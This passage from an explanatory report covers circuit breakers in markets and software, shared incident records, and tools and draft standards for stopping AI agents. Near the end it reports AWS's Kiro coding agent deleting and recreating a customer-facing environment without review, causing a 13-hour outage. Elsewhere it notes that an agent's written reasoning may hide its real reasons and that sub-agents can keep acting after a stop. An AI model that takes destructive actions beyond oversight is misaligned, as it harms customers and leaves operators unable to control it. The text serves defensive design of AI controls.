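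An auction needs enough buyers and sellers, and there may be too few at night. Five US exchanges plan to start trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. will generally be 20% and stay fixed overnight. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m. If a stock closes at $50 and last trades at $54, it can trade overnight between $40 (20% below $50) and $64.80 (20% above $54).

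A stock that reaches its overnight price limit will not be paused automatically. The listing exchange may halt it, for example if the price band keeps the market from finding a price, but the stock then cannot reopen until the overnight session ends. Exchanges will collect evidence on how this works before they propose permanent rules.

### Market-wide halts

A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading in all US stocks for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies, according to CertFuel, a training site for securities exams.

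The index fell 7% and triggered a trading halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. It fell further after each halt, but its decline never reached 13%. An industry working group that reviewed these days judged that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. The group could not observe the same days without halts, and its members included the exchanges that run the mechanism.

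China's experience with a circuit breaker in January 2016 was much worse. The breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first day of the new rule, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

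The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably part of the problem. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from doing so. Other pressures included a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large investors.

South Korea's thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%, and its market has reached the first one often in 2026. The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026) counted a halt on 15 October as the ninth of the year. At 9:07 that day, a mechanism called a "sidecar" temporarily blocked computer-driven sell orders linked to index futures, according to UA.News' *South Korea’s Kospi falls 8%; trading halts triggered on Kospi and Kosdaq*. Ordinary trading continued, but prices kept falling, and the full halt followed at 12:38.

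UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026) reports that the index must stay below the threshold for one minute before the circuit breaker halts trading. During the 20-minute halt, traders can cancel orders but not enter new ones, and a ten-minute auction is held before normal trading resumes. The index closed down 7.57% on 15 October.

Trading halted again on 6 November, two minutes after the opening. The index was down 8.7% at its lowest point and closed down 6.02%, according to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. The fall did not come near 15% on either day, so there was no second halt like China's. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, but two days of trading are too few to prove it.

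IBTimes Australia also reports that two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up more than half of the index. If they made up exactly half of it and fell 12% while all other shares fell 4%, the index would fall 8% and trading would stop for every company in it. An operator who uses an average to trigger a system-wide disable should check whether one or two large components dominate that average.

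### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. If many do this, they push the price toward the threshold and cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how the prospect of a halt can hasten selling even when every trader behaves sensibly. A fund that must sell shares today would prefer to spread its sales over the afternoon, since selling quickly lowers the price it gets. When the index is close to a halt, waiting could mean not selling at all, so the fund accepts the lower price and sells now. In his model, this early selling makes prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely.

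*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. The optimists cannot adjust these positions while trading is halted, so they have to sell shares and reduce their borrowing before a halt. The pessimists then set the price, which becomes more volatile as it approaches the threshold that triggers the halt.

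Evidence from real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined five-minute price changes in Taiwan, where a stock could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices accelerated clearly toward the upper limit but only weakly toward the lower one. Fear of being unable to sell cannot explain this pattern by itself, because that fear should be strongest when prices fall. *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2004) studied the US halt of 27 October 1997 and found that trading sped up as the market approached the threshold.

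*On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange. Prices approaching a limit tended to turn back. In Spain, reaching the limit led to an auction of about five minutes, whereas a Taiwanese stock could remain stuck at its limit for the rest of the day. This may account for some of the difference, because traders have less reason to rush if they will be shut out only briefly.

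The working group that studied the March 2020 halts also found little sign of a magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, so traders had hardly any time to react to an approaching threshold. More generally, bad news can make prices fall increasingly fast even without a circuit breaker, so researchers testing for the effect have to estimate how prices would have moved without a threshold. Theory gives good reason to expect a magnet effect when halts are long and thresholds are close together, but the evidence does not show that halts generally cause one.

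Software can respond to an expected trip in the same way. Suppose Birch stops accepting outside requests once its queue reaches a certain length, and Cedar's router learns to predict this. Whenever the queue approached that length, the router might send its requests early and so trip the breaker. Birch could reduce the incentive to send early by cutting outside requests gradually or keeping the interruption short.

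### What other systems can borrow

Independent layers of protection are the feature of securities markets most useful to other distributed systems. A firm's own limits can stop a faulty algorithm before it affects anyone else, and price bands reduce the damage if those limits fail. Each layer needs its own measurements, as Ash's router and its monitor do.

Published thresholds let other operators prepare for a trip and test their responses. They also let people and algorithms anticipate a trip, and may help an attacker cause one. An operator can reduce these problems by sharing the rule and the fallback with its partners while keeping some exact settings private, as with the randomized delays that help prevent many devices from disconnecting at once.

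Ash, Birch and Cedar could adapt coordinated reopening fairly directly. After a shared fault, their routers could calculate and exchange traffic shares without acting on them. If the combined plans would send Birch 1,400 requests a second when it can serve 1,000, the companies could correct the plans before any router regained control. One company would need the authority to declare that the plans fit the available capacity, much like the listing exchange in a market reopening.

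The halt itself is much harder to copy in other systems. A market can stop for 15 minutes because most trades can wait, and a pause gives people time to work out what shares are worth. A ticket site that stopped for 15 minutes would fail its customers, and a telephone network that did so could cut off emergency calls. These systems need a fallback that keeps the service running. Korea's sidecar comes closer to this than a full halt does, since it blocks certain automated orders while other trading continues.

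A trading kill switch also leaves completed trades in place, although RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel unfilled orders. When Knight stopped its router, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions and had no equivalent of SOL's CleanUp function to reverse them.

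## Shared observability: what components report and who can see it

Knight Capital had evidence of its fault before the market opened, but only in emails that nobody treated as alerts. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what each component will report, in what form, and who will receive it.

### What one component should report

Before a trip, Ash's staff need to know whether the router's inputs are sound and whether its decisions are serving customers well. During a trip, they need to know whether the switch worked and what has replaced the router. Afterwards, they need to find the cause and judge whether the trip was necessary. Seven kinds of report cover most of these needs.

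| Report | Ash's version | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input health | Age and range of the response times that Birch and Cedar publish | Staff see bad decisions but not the bad data behind them |
| Version | The model, settings and data format in use | Nobody can check whether a change came just before the trouble |
| Decisions and outcomes | Traffic shares chosen, and how long customers then waited | A router that is fast but wrong appears healthy |
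| Heartbeat | A message every few seconds | Staff may not notice that the program has stopped |
| Switch state | In control, off, or calculating without control | Staff may believe that an active router is off |
| Fallback in use | The fixed 80/10/10 table | Birch and Cedar cannot explain the change in their load |
| Who acted | The automatic condition, or the person on duty | Nobody knows whom to ask before restarting |

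The switch state is easy to get wrong. Suppose Ash runs 200 copies of its router and sends them all a disable command. If 196 confirm they are off, the other four may have crashed, lost contact or kept running. Even a confirmation proves only that the program processed the command. Ash should also check the machines that carry the traffic to make sure the traffic shares now match the fixed table.

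The outcome of a decision appears only later, so each decision needs an identifier that lets staff match it with the response times that followed. Without one, staff can see that the router moved traffic and that some requests slowed down, but not whether the slow requests were the ones it moved.

Storing every decision indefinitely is often too expensive. A component can instead keep the last ten minutes of decisions in memory, overwriting the oldest, and save them when it trips. At 1,000 decisions a second and 500 bytes each, ten minutes of data takes 300 megabytes. A separate process should hold this data, because a program that crashes loses whatever was in its own memory.

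### Metrics, logs and traces

Telemetry usually takes three forms. A metric is a number measured repeatedly, such as the share of slow requests in each ten-second window. A log is a series of timestamped entries about events, such as trips. A trace follows one piece of work through all the programs that handle it. It consists of *spans*. Each span records when a step started and ended and which larger step it belonged to, so staff can reassemble the steps even if they ran on different machines.

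Metrics suit disable conditions because collecting them and comparing them with a limit takes few resources, but they hide individual cases. Traces show those cases in detail but take up so much space that many operators keep only a sample. If an operator keeps a random 1% and a fault affects 20 requests, the sample has an 82% chance of including none of them. Trips are rare and important enough to record every time.

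OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats and software for logs, metrics and traces, so that a company can combine telemetry from programs that different teams wrote. Its semantic conventions standardize field names. In the conventions for generative AI, as Wu describes them, the root span covers an agent's whole run, and each child span covers one round of reasoning, call to a language model, use of a tool or handover to another agent. Standard fields record which model the agent requested and how many tokens, or fragments of text, went in and out.

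Suppose Cedar has an AI agent that manages its network links. An alarm reports errors on link A, and the agent moves the traffic to link B. The trace might contain a root span of 21 seconds with five child spans:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Model reads the alarm | 6 |
| Tool fetches the load on each link | 2 |
| Model chooses link B | 5 |
| Tool changes the configuration | 3 |
| Model checks the result | 5 |

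Every step succeeded, but the load figures were six hours old and link B was nearly full. Three minutes later, it began to drop packets. The trace shows how long each step took and that no tool returned an error, but it shows that the choice was bad only if Cedar also recorded the age of the data and linked the trace to the later packet loss.

Wu criticizes OpenTelemetry as a passive system for measuring performance that can track how a program runs but is poorly suited to evaluating an agent's decisions. It has no built-in way to observe an agent's reasoning or confidence, and it cannot mark a step as high-risk and suspended until a person approves it.

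The criticism is fair of the defaults, but an operator can work around much of it. OpenTelemetry accepts custom fields, so Cedar could add the age of the data or a score from a separate program that evaluates decisions. Other companies would not know what Cedar's fields meant, however, so the lack of agreed names is the larger gap. The approval problem is harder because OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a span only when the step ends. A step that waits two hours for approval may not appear until the wait is over, so Cedar would need to log the start of the wait as a separate event.

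The project released the generative AI conventions with the label "Development", which means names may still change. If an update renames a field that a disable condition reads, the condition may receive no data and never trip. Cedar should pin the version of the conventions it uses and raise an alert when an expected field disappears.

### What the ICON drafts would require

Wu's problem statement is one of two July 2026 proposals known as ICON (intervention, control and observability for network management agents). The other is *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026). All four of its authors also worked on the problem statement, so neither proposal is independent support for the other.

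Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and they expire in January 2027 unless renewed or replaced. No IETF working group had adopted Wu's draft when it appeared. The drafts use the capitalized "MUST" of internet standards, but nobody is obliged to follow them. They also do not specify which protocol or data format would carry the information.

The architecture puts agents and their tools in an *execution plane* and the software that supervises them in a separate *management plane*, with human oversight above both. Observations flow up from the agents, while limits and emergency instructions flow down. The management plane may be part of an existing network management system, a separate platform or another AI agent. A supervising agent that runs on the same model as the agents it watches risks a common-cause failure.

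Ma and colleagues set four requirements for observability:

- **OBS-1, execution trajectory.** Operators can see the agent's reasoning, plans, executed steps and observations of the network. For a network change, the record connects the reasoning to the exact configuration changes and to the state of the network afterwards.
- **OBS-2, reasoning provenance.** Operators can see how the agent understood its task, how confident it was and what evidence justified the decision, including the alarms or measurements that prompted it.
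- **OBS-3, agent metrics.** Operators can collect figures such as the delay before actions complete, failed management operations, configuration rollbacks, tokens used and tasks completed.
- **OBS-4, auditability.** A log that nobody can alter lets investigators trace an outcome to the agent's interpretation of its task, the model's inference or a tool.

In Cedar's case, OBS-1 would have connected the configuration change to the packet loss on link B, and OBS-2 would have led investigators to the load figures. The metrics in OBS-3 would probably have looked normal, because the agent completed its task quickly and no operation failed. They would have shown a rollback only after somebody had noticed the damage. Cedar would still need a disable condition based on what customers experience.

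OBS-4 addresses the difficulty of establishing who was responsible for a failure, which grows with the number of companies involved. Wu notes that this difficulty arises because one agent may depend on separate suppliers for its model, hosting, software framework and tools. The log would have to include records from all of them, but the drafts do not explain how an operator could compel a supplier to provide its records.

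A permanent log of an agent's reasoning, the network's alarms and every configuration change would be very useful to an attacker. It could also contain passwords or personal data that the operator later needs to delete, which is difficult in a log designed never to change. Ma and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying that the requirements introduce no additional security vulnerabilities, although they do say that systems implementing them need safeguards such as access control.

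### When the reasons are not in the record

OBS-1 and OBS-2 work best if a model writes down the reasoning that leads to its decisions. But a language model can reach a decision without writing out the steps, and an explanation it writes may leave out what determined the choice. An operator who stores every word an agent writes, as OBS-1 requires, may still not have the reason for a decision. Wu warns that security controls have limited ability to check an agent's internal reasoning, so a mistake in it may go unnoticed until the agent acts on it.

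An agent's written reasoning is still worth collecting because it may show that the agent has misunderstood its task or relied on bad data. But a disable condition should not depend on that reasoning when a direct measurement is available. Cedar can have its network equipment log each configuration change and the result, so these records stay accurate even if the agent's written reasoning is wrong or missing.

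Staff can also test an explanation. If Cedar's agent wrote that it chose link B because B had the lowest load, they can rerun the decision with a much higher load on B. They should repeat the test several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same input. If the agent keeps choosing B, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The test requires the original inputs and the same model version, which are among the first things lost if nobody plans to save them.

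Confidence scores need checking too. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in each of 200 decisions, but only 140 (70%) turn out well. A rule that sends decisions to a person only when confidence is below 80% would miss many of the agent's mistakes.

### How Microsoft lost sight of its own outage

Good telemetry from every component may not explain a failure that arises from how the components affect each other. On 12 November 2026, such a failure cut off most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, for almost a day. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft said the outage was unrelated to AI agents. However, the outage spread through automatic decisions about traffic.

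Connections to Exchange Online pass through gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made these servers unresponsive under increased load. The defect came from a change Microsoft began rolling out in July. Load tests missed it because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

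Three conditions then coincided. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. At 01:07 UTC, an automatic failover moved Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and North American traffic reached its daily peak about 15 hours after the failover. Microsoft considered this combination normal, and it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

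Microsoft's account of the outage changed as it learned more. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), based on the preliminary findings, attributes the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. A shared record of an incident therefore needs numbered revisions, so that readers know which version they have.

When gateway servers stopped responding, the traffic system redirected their requests to servers that still worked. This is the usual response to a few broken machines, but here the added load triggered the same defect in healthy servers. If half of a group of equally loaded servers stop and the rest receive all the traffic, the load on each remaining server doubles, and if 80% stop, it rises fivefold. Mint reports that Microsoft divides its gateway capacity into units with barriers meant to stop failures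 from spreading between them, but a separate fault disabled the barriers. Once North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and the failure spread there. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

Each redirection made sense for the requests it moved, since their server had stopped and another was available. Anyone monitoring the whole gateway would have seen the number of working servers fall after each redirection. Microsoft could have used that drop as a disable condition, for example by stopping all transfers between regions once a fifth of the servers in one region had failed within ten minutes. Customers in that region would have lost service, but those elsewhere would probably have kept it.

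Microsoft's staff also had trouble identifying the problem. The company first cited elevated load across several regions, according to IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat as Microsoft Teams Falters*. El Cronista reports that by 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, Microsoft had traced it to the number of unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic.

Server failures and traffic increases are easy to confuse because both raise the load on each working server. Suppose 1,000 servers share a million requests a minute, or 1,000 each. If 400 servers fail, the other 600 receive about 1,667 each. A 67% rise in traffic to all 1,000 servers would produce the same reading on each machine. To distinguish the two cases, staff need to see the total number of requests and the number of working servers on the same screen.

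Users noticed the disruption before Microsoft announced it. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline* gives figures from Downdetector, which collects user complaints. Reports about Outlook began climbing at about 17:25 UTC. An hour later, reports about five Microsoft services had reached 19,650 a minute, compared with fewer than 15 on an average Thursday. Microsoft first posted publicly about mailboxes at about 17:55. Its status page also went offline briefly, as Cloudflare's and Google's had in 2025.

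Complaints can reveal that a service is failing but not why. Microsoft had plenty of diagnostic data but no single place to combine it. The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), a Reuters report, describes responders exchanging more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats. They struggled to keep track of theories and decisions because the data lay in separate tracking systems. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, called the situation a "fog of war". At ten seconds per message, one person would have needed about 31 hours to read all the messages, which is longer than the outage lasted.

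A shared timeline would have listed the Teams failover, the capacity out for maintenance and the falling number of servers together. That might have shortened the search for the July defect, though even a perfect timeline would not have revealed the defect directly. Microsoft's usual ways of reversing a change could not help quickly, because the faulty change had reached every region months earlier. Engineers began to reverse it at 07:20 UTC the next day. Each server had to leave service, restart, receive the patch, restart again and return. Waiting requests overwhelmed some of the servers as they came back. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the end of the disruption as 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began.

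Microsoft aims to resolve incidents worldwide within an hour and plans to use AI agents to help engineers interpret health data. Those agents will have the same difficulty as the engineers if the data stays scattered. Microsoft also plans to make its failure zones smaller and divide up its gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). These changes could limit the damage even when nobody understands the cause.

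### A minimal common trip record

Microsoft owned all the systems involved, but Ash, Birch and Cedar are separate companies with different software, so they need a record that each can produce and read without access to the others' systems. They have no accepted format to adopt. Wu finds no standard audit record even for quality gates, the checkpoints at which agent software decides whether work may proceed.

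The table proposes a minimal record and fills it in for Ash's trip.

| Field | Ash's entry |
|---|---|
| Number and revision | Ash-0412, revision 1 |
| Component, version and extent | Learned router, model 41, all of Ash's copies |
| Time of trip | 09:14:30 UTC, accurate to 0.1 seconds |
| Condition | More than 5% of requests over two seconds in three successive windows |
| Measurements | 7%, 12%, 19% |
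| Basis | Ash's own measurements |
| Who or what acted | Automatic condition |
| Fallback | Ash serves 80%; Birch and Cedar get 10% each |
| Effect on others | Less traffic to Birch, more to Cedar |
| Suspected cause | Unknown |
| State | Off; next update by 09:30 |

Software can fill in everything here except the suspected cause within a second, so Ash should send the record without waiting for a diagnosis. Revision 2 might add that Birch appears to publish its times in seconds. A later revision would include the restart time and whether the trip was necessary or unwanted. The companies need that verdict, as well as a count of trips, to work out how often their monitors were wrong.

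The time needs a stated accuracy because distributed computers do not share a clock. If Ash records a trip at 09:14:30 and Birch records one at 09:14:32, but their clocks may differ by three seconds, nobody can tell which tripped first. That matters when one trip may have caused the other.

A company is most likely to leave out the effect on others, since its own staff do not need that field. In a record of the Teams failover at 01:07, the field would have read "more traffic to the Exchange Online gateway". The gateway's staff could have compared the extra load with the capacity they expected at the afternoon peak. They might still have judged the load safe, because they did not know about the defect.

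### Grid recorders, route collectors and sharing centres

After the 2003 blackout, investigators had thousands of records from different electricity companies, but putting the events in order was slow and tedious because many of the recorders' clocks were out of sync. The US-Canadian task force recommended that all recorders follow a common time source. NERC's standard PRC-002 now requires recording equipment at selected points on the grid, with clocks accurate to within two milliseconds of universal time. Owners must keep the data available for ten days and provide it on request in common file formats.

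These recorders store detailed measurements locally, and investigators collect them after a disturbance. This keeps routine costs and disclosure low, but it does not help staff during the event and depends on recorders being in the right places. Ash, Birch and Cedar could do the same by sharing only the short trip record immediately and storing the detailed measurements locally for a fixed period in case an investigation needs them.

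Networks on the internet use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach. Volunteer networks send copies of the announcements they receive to route collectors, which continuously publish them in archives that anyone can download. The best-known collectors belong to RouteViews at the University of Oregon and to RIPE NCC, the registry for internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions.

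In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally announced a route for some of YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC reconstructed what followed from its own archive, without needing records from Pakistan Telecom. The false route appeared at 18:47 UTC, YouTube announced a competing route at 20:07, and the network that had passed on the false route withdrew it at 21:01. A collector can thus expose a fault that the responsible operator has not noticed or does not want to admit.

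Collectors record only announcements, not the reasons for them or the amount of traffic that followed. They also miss routes that no volunteer receives. For learned routers, the nearest equivalent would be an independent service that sends test requests to all three companies and publishes the response times. It would have exposed Birch's unit error without access to any company's software.

Incident-sharing centres handle information that companies won't publish. In the United States, many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where members exchange reports of cyberattacks. The centres commonly label each report with the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts a report to the people who received it, amber to their organizations and, usually, clients who need it, and green to the wider community. Clear allows publication. The labels depend on trust, because nothing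 technical stops a member from forwarding a red report.

The electricity industry's information-sharing centre is part of NERC, which also enforces reliability standards. NERC keeps the two functions separate so that a company can report an incident without giving evidence to its regulator. Without that separation, members might report less, just as counting manual reactor shutdowns could make staff slower to shut down a reactor.

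Voluntary sharing can also decline. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that reports on one federal exchange for cyber threats had fallen by more than 90% in two years, after a major contributor stopped taking part. A trip-sharing scheme between three companies would be even more fragile. The companies could write the duty to report into the contract that sets their traffic shares.

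### What a shared record can reveal

A company may hesitate to share trips because they show customers and competitors how often its systems fail. Regular data on spare capacity could also help competitors coordinate their prices, which competition law restricts, and an AI agent's log may include confidential instructions or customers' data. The minimal record avoids most of these problems by leaving out the agent's reasoning and reporting the fallback instead of the company's total capacity.

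Measurements can reveal a threshold even if the record leaves it out. If Ash's records show that its router tripped at 5.1%, 5.4% and 7%, and its public response times show that it stayed on at 4.9%, an attacker can infer a limit of about 5%. The attacker could then keep the measurement just below the limit, or push it just above to disable the router. Ash could publish only ranges, such as "5–10%", and give exact figures to Birch and Cedar. Outsiders could then no longer check Ash's arithmetic, though its partners still could.

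Publishing a component's current state is sometimes more dangerous than publishing the threshold. If Cloudflare announced that its bot classifier was off and traffic was passing unscored, bot operators would know when to attack. Customers also need to know, so that they can turn on other protection. The component's operator can tell customers at once through a restricted channel and publish the record after restoring the component. But if the incident affects many thousands of customers, the message will probably leak.

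### False reports and copied trips

A digital signature can prove that a record came from Ash and that nobody has changed it, but not that the record is correct. Ash's monitor may be faulty, or an attacker may control Ash's systems. If Birch and Cedar disabled their own routers automatically whenever Ash reported a trip, a single error or break-in at Ash would disable all three.

Copying also multiplies ordinary false alarms. Suppose ten companies run healthy routers, and each company's monitor independently gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. If each company acts only on its own monitor, each router trips unnecessarily in 0.1% of checks. If every company also copies the others, any one false alarm disables all ten routers at once, so each router trips unnecessarily in about 1% of checks, roughly ten times as often.

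A copied trip can also be mistaken for independent confirmation of a fault. In the earlier example of a rare fault, the chance that the fault was real was 9% after one alarm and 99% after two independent alarms. Suppose a fault in a shared feed would affect both Ash and Birch, and Cedar learns that both have tripped. If each relied on its own measurements, Cedar has strong evidence of a fault. If Birch only copied Ash, the chance of a real fault is still 9%. Economists call a run of copied decisions an *information cascade*. The "basis" field in the record lets Cedar tell whether Birch relied on its own measurements or copied Ash.

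A 9% chance would still exceed Ash's 5% threshold for switching off a router. That threshold is based on a needless switch to the fixed table costing $1,000 and a faulty router costing $19,000. If everyone switches together and the combined fallbacks overload some sites, a needless switch might cost each company $5,000. The threshold then rises to 5,000 / 24,000, or about 21%, so one company's alarm no longer justifies a trip by all the others.

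Cedar can make better use of Ash's report by immediately comparing Birch's published response times with its own measurements. If they disagree widely, Cedar disables its router and records its measurements as the reason. If they agree, Cedar leaves the router on, prepares for the extra traffic from Ash's fallback, and checks more often until Ash closes its record.

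## Stopping AI agents: tools, guidance and proposed laws

When Ash's router trips, a fixed table takes over and the router no longer affects new requests. An AI agent is harder to stop because it works through other systems, which may keep carrying out its instructions after the agent's process has ended.

### What continues after an agent stops

Suppose Cedar's network agent misreads an alarm. By 10:00 it has moved traffic to link B, scheduled another change for 10:30, and passed part of the job to a sub-agent on a different server. Cedar's staff end the agent's process at 10:05. Link B is still overloaded, the scheduler will still make the 10:30 change, and the sub-agent keeps working because it is a separate process.

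The agent's access can also continue after the agent is stopped. To show that it may use another system, an agent usually presents a token, which is data that a login service issues for a limited time. If the agent obtained a one-hour token at 10:00 and shared it with the sub-agent, the sub-agent can use it until 11:00. At one action every two seconds, the sub-agent could take 1,650 more actions after the staff thought they had dealt with the problem.

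An opinion article in Gulf News describes a similar difficulty with payments. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Staff have to find out whether it has gone through and whether anyone can still stop it.

Operators have five main ways to intervene, and each leaves something undone.

| Method | What it stops | What can continue | Effect on recovery |
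|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and save state | The agent's next step | Sub-agents and queued work | Staff can inspect the task and resume it |
| End the process | The program on one machine | Sub-agents, queued work and use of valid tokens | Unsaved working memory is lost |
| Revoke credentials | New requests to systems that check them | Work those systems have already accepted | Staff can inspect the agent while it runs |
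| Cut network access | Traffic on the blocked links | Local actions and work already handed over | The block may also cut off telemetry |
| Roll back | Nothing | The agent, which may repeat the change | Reversible changes are undone |

Cedar needs several of these. Its staff could first revoke the credentials that the agent and sub-agent share, then end both processes and cancel the scheduled change. They should roll back last, once nothing still running could repeat the mistake.

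A pause is better when the harm is minor, because it lets staff see what the agent was about to do. However, it can leave a job half finished. If a change involves two network devices and the agent has configured only one, traffic may have no route until someone completes or reverses the change.

Wu points out that the pause features available today are built into particular software frameworks. LangGraph, for example, lets an agent pause for a person's guidance and then resume, but a supervising system outside the framework has no standard way to trigger this. CrewAI can cap the number of attempts an agent makes at a task, which prevents endless loops. Ending a process or revoking a key works from outside the framework, but usually provides no option between letting the agent run and stopping it completely.

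### What the ICON draft requires

The ICON architecture draft by Ma and colleagues sets four requirements for intervention, of which INT-1 is the most important in an emergency. INT-1 requires a hard stop, with or without an immediate rollback, and a pause that preserves the agent's state. Both must work regardless of what the agent's language model is doing and whether the agent responds.

To meet this requirement, the stop command has to go to something the agent does not control, such as the operating system that runs it or the service that issues its tokens. SOL's CleanUp function follows the same principle. A typed instruction to stop is not enough, because an agent caught in a loop may never process it, and a model that does process it may misinterpret it.

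The draft allows the management plane to be another AI agent. Staff would give it many orders in ordinary language, which it would translate into commands. If a language model does the translating, the emergency stop again depends on a model's reasoning. Operators should therefore keep a fixed stop command that needs no translation.

INT-2 requires that the supervisor can reverse an agent's actions at three levels. A workflow rollback undoes one or more steps and keeps the rest. For instance, staff setting up a new device could undo a failed configuration script without discarding software the device had already downloaded. A task rollback undoes a whole job, and a context rollback undoes every related job in the same conversation.

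Larger rollbacks are more likely to conflict with later work. Suppose Cedar's agent carries out three jobs in one conversation, the first of which moves traffic off link A. An engineer then disconnects link A for repair. A context rollback would restore the original settings and send traffic to the disconnected link. Staff need to compare the old settings with the current state of the network before restoring them. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed.

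INT-3 covers escalation, in which an agent passes a decision, along with its context and reasoning, to a person or a more senior agent. INT-4 covers correction, in which a supervisor can clarify the goal, add a limit, supply better data or edit actions the agent has not yet taken. In the earlier example, Cedar could have used INT-4 to replace the six-hour-old load figures and let the agent plan again.

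Correction is less disruptive than a shutdown and may be enough for an ordinary mistake. But correction only helps if the agent can still use the supervisor's guidance, and escalation only helps if the agent recognizes that it needs help, so neither can replace a way to stop the agent from outside.

### Two commercial switches

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, offers a kill switch for AI agents that consists of three manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but any it already holds remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

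If other agents get tokens from the same authorization server, disabling that server will eventually stop them too. A company that wants to stop one agent at a time should check whether its agents share a server before an emergency.

Alerts and policy violations do not trigger Okta's switch. The company plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it tells customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and written procedures.

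Short-lived tokens reduce the harm if someone forgets to revoke them. If Cedar's sub-agent had a five-minute token instead of a one-hour one, it would lose access within five minutes of the service refusing to renew the token. However, each agent would have to renew its token 12 times as often and, as with Amazon's expiring leases, would depend more on the service that renews it.

In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced a switch for shutting down AI agents. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that security staff can use it to stop an agent's process, prevent it from starting again and cut off its access to their company's network. Blocking restarts is useful because server software often restarts programs automatically when they stop.

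These functions do not undo the agent's completed actions or cancel instructions that other systems have accepted. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. With either product, the operator still has to arrange the necessary signals and records beforehand.

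ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed said their organization had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells security software and so benefits from concern about missing shutdown controls.

### The Kiro outage

Even an instant switch would have done little in an outage at AWS in mid-December 2025. Engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their AWS spending, without a person's involvement. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, according to four people familiar with the matter. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China.

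Stopping Kiro after it had deleted the environment would not have brought the environment back. Staff could have prevented the outage by denying Kiro permission to delete the environment or by requiring someone's approval first. The ICON draft requires that operators be able to apply both kinds of control, by limiting which devices, tools and settings an agent can use and by marking certain operations as needing human approval.

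Amazon called the AI's involvement a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It blamed access control, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

Kiro chose to delete the environment, and nobody reviewed that choice before it took effect. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could also have deleted it. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review, which adds the missing check. Jacobs also reports that the outages added to several AWS employees' concerns about automation that removes human oversight, and that one senior employee called the outages small but foreseeable.

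Agents often have more permissions than they need because their tasks vary. Wu explains that permissions chosen for a typical task may be too narrow for an unusual one, so operators tend to grant more than most tasks require. One solution is to issue a separate credential for each task. For example, an agent asked to report on spending could receive a credential that gives it read-only access to billing data for an hour.

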